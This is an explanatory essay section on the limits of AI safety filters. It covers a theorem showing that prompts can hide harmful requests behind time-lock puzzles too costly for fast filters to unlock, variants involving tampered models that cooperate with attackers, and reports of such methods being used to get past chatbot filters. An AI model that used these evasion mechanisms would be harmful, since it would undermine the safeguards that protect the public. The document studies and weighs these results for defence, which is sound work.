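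Nobody knows h(x) for most questions, because people who intend harm rarely say so. The bound shows that some errors on dual-use requests are unavoidable, but not how many.

### Filters weaker than the model

Even when a text contains all the necessary information, a filter may lack the computing power to extract it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a theorem about this case. (Ball also led the 2024 study of 25 types of jailbreak.)

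The theorem concerns a filter that checks prompts before they reach a more powerful model. Its developers can train it on examples and on the model's replies to test prompts, but the filter can't use the model's weights or hidden states while it runs. It must also pass nearly all prompts from some large and varied source of benign ones, so it can't just block everything.

The theorem states that for any such source, there exist a model and a method of generating adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones.

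The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that takes little time to lock but a much longer, preset time to unlock, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers have candidates for such puzzles but no proof that they are secure. The 2025 paper uses a candidate from 1996, which is secure only if nobody can find a shortcut through a long chain of squarings. Roughly, the adversarial prompt hides a harmful request behind more computation than the filter can perform. The model can perform that computation, so it recovers the request and answers it.

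Two sources of prompts are computationally indistinguishable if no test within a given time limit gives noticeably different results on them. For a filter that flags a share d of adversarial prompts and a share f of innocent ones, this means

|d − f| ≤ δ

where δ is a very small number that shrinks as the puzzles get larger. A filter that flags 0.1% of innocent prompts would therefore catch only about 0.1% of the adversarial ones, and its AUC would be close to 0.5.

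No amount of computation could separate the 1,000 identical questions, because their texts are the same. A prompt with a hidden request does differ in its text from a benign one, so a test given enough time could tell them apart. The model detects this difference whenever it recovers the hidden request.

The theorem also applies to sentence encoders that run much faster than the model. If a quick classifier could use such an encoder's vectors to tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones, the encoder and classifier together would be a fast filter of the kind the theorem rules out.

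Ball, Gluch and colleagues also proved versions that cover stronger filters. In the table, "any feasible filter" means any filter whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Filter checks | What the attacker and model share | Assumption | Filters ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nothing secret | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
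| Prompts | The model's public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption exists | Any feasible filter |
| Prompts | A secret key | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Any feasible filter |
| Replies, along with prompts | Nothing secret | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any feasible filter, even one slower than the model |

The two versions with keys require a model that cooperates with the attacker, as it might if someone had tampered with it. Another theorem extends the result to filters that edit prompts instead of blocking them, as long as a hidden watermark in the text could survive the edits.

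The result on replies depends on an unusual definition of harm. Ball, Gluch and colleagues assume a measure of a reply's eventual consequences that neither the model nor the filter can access. They construct a model and a measure of harm such that no feasible filter can distinguish the model's harmful replies from safe ones. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on a filter that looks for openly dangerous instructions.

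Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. In the version published at a 2026 conference, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, they write that filtering requires about as much computing power as the model itself, along with access to its internals, and that government auditors should therefore have access to models' weights.

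### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that some models have no adequate fast filter, not that all models lack one or that ordinary harmful prompts are inseparable from benign ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues designed their model to find and carry out hidden requests, which they acknowledge may seem contrived. The model almost always behaves like a normal one on innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

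An outside body might want a filter that works for every model, and a single counterexample rules this out, but a developer only needs a filter for its own model. Contrived flaws can still lead to real losses. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), researchers inspired by the theorem exploited the gap in computing power in practice, getting forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues describe the same experiments as defeating safeguards inside the models, so it's unclear how far the results apply to separate filters.

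The word "always" in Quanta's title is too strong, because the theorem covers only prompt filters far weaker than the model. If the model can run for t steps, the proof rules out filters limited to well under t^c steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If c were 0.5 and the model could run for a trillion steps, the proof would rule out filters limited to well under a million. The theorem would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. The proof on prompt filters therefore doesn't establish the claim that filtering needs resources comparable to the model's.

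The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internals, although access to the weights isn't enough by itself. The main version of the proof doesn't depend on keeping the model secret, so a fast filter with a copy of the weights would still fail if it couldn't do the necessary computation. But an auditor who studied the weights might discover that the model checks for hidden requests. A probe could also read the hidden states after the model had done the necessary computation, which would add little processing.

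Such a probe would miss a hidden request if it read only the prompt's hidden states and the model recovered the request later, while writing its reasoning. The harm signal for CodeAttack prompts partly returned once the reply had begun, which suggests that probing later states can help. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any method based on the model's internals will work.

### A claim based on Gödel's theorem

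In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. If the claim is correct, it would be a further limit on filters, however much computing power they had.

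Vassilev's 2025 manuscript, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that any checker will fail to verify some true statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", where the prompt is one that a policy forbids. This doesn't support the claim that no prompt filter can be complete, because a filter only has to determine whether the policy forbids a prompt, not how long a program must be to output it.

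A policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the argument applies to it, yet a simple text search enforces it without error. The argument also relies on a procedure that goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that it can already identify them.

Vassilev's practical advice is sensible even without the proof. He recommends that developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

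### What signals beyond the prompt can add

A filter can also use information from outside the prompt, such as the earlier conversation or the user's verified profession. The bound then applies separately to each combination of prompt and outside information. This information lowers the smallest possible error only if it changes some of the filter's decisions.

Vassilev gives the example of an ambiguous request to show how people break banks' encryption systems. The person could want a historical analysis, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack. A follow-up question can establish which one they want, but not why they want it, because they may lie about their reasons.

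People sometimes reveal a harmful purpose. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks how to whittle a knife so they can kill their sister. Claude should refuse and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to be joking. But people with a harmful purpose have good reason not to mention it, so its absence from a prompt is weak evidence of good intent.

An unverified claim of a good purpose can make it more likely that the sender is harmful. If 30% of the 980 harmless senders and 90% of the 20 harmful ones say they need the answer for work, the claim comes from 294 harmless senders and 18 harmful ones. Nearly 6% of the people who make the claim are then harmful, compared with 2% of all senders. If harmless senders made the claim at a higher rate than harmful ones, the share would fall below 2%. Anthropic argues that such claims can still matter because a person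 who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result.

Reading more of a user's history also helps a filter catch misuse spread across many harmless-looking requests, but even a filter that read all of it could miss the pattern if the user split the requests among several accounts.

Reading the model's reply helps to expose disguised prompts, but it can't reveal which of the 1,000 people intend harm. The model produces the reply from the prompt and some random choices, neither of which depends on the sender's intent. For identical prompts, therefore,

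P(harmful intent | prompt, reply) = P(harmful intent | prompt)

Developers can instead change the reply so that it helps harmless users more than harmful ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The training rewards helpful replies and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity, so the model can answer partially instead of guessing the user's intent.

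Suppose 980 of 1,000 users are harmless and 20 are harmful, and that a harmful answer is as bad as 49 wrongful refusals. Refusing everyone and answering everyone are then equally bad, each equivalent to 980 wrongful refusals. A partial answer that meets 80% of harmless users' needs and does 10% of the harm would be equivalent to 980 × 0.2 + 20 × 49 × 0.1 = 294 wrongful refusals. This works only if the details that harmless users need differ from those that enable harm.

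Models are not yet good at finding such answers. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave any unsafe reply a 0. On dual-use prompts, the 20 models averaged 0.48, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63. Most of the lost score came from unsafe replies, since safe replies to dual-use prompts were nearly as helpful as safe replies to benign ones.

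Uppaal and colleagues found that keeping an answer general didn't reliably make it safe. High-level answers on the original topic were often unsafe, while concrete answers to a safer version of the task were unsafe much less often. This may be partly because some requests are easier to turn into safer tasks. Two of the models tested also helped carry out the study. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped check them and graded all the replies.

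Verifying users adds information that an attacker can't simply type. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 senders have verified credentials and only one of them intends harm, leaving 19 harmful senders among the other 400. If only the verified group gets answers, there is one harmful answer and 381 wrongful refusals. If a harmful answer is again as bad as 49 wrongful refusals, the total harm equals 430 wrongful refusals, less than half the harm of treating everyone alike. If the two errors were equally bad, credentials wouldn't help, because answering everyone would still be the best policy for both groups.

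Wybitul proposes requiring different credentials for different topics. For example, protocols for CRISPR gene editing might require an identity check, while details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. The classifier would then only have to recognise the topic, which should be easier than judging intent. A jailbreak could still disguise the topic, however.

If developers required credentials only for requests they would otherwise refuse, harmless users would gain a way to get an answer. Requiring them also for questions that models now answer freely could stop more misuse but would inconvenience harmless users. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. He presents the system as an untested proposal and warns that linking requests to real identities creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Researchers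 in countries that don't issue the required certificates could also lose access.
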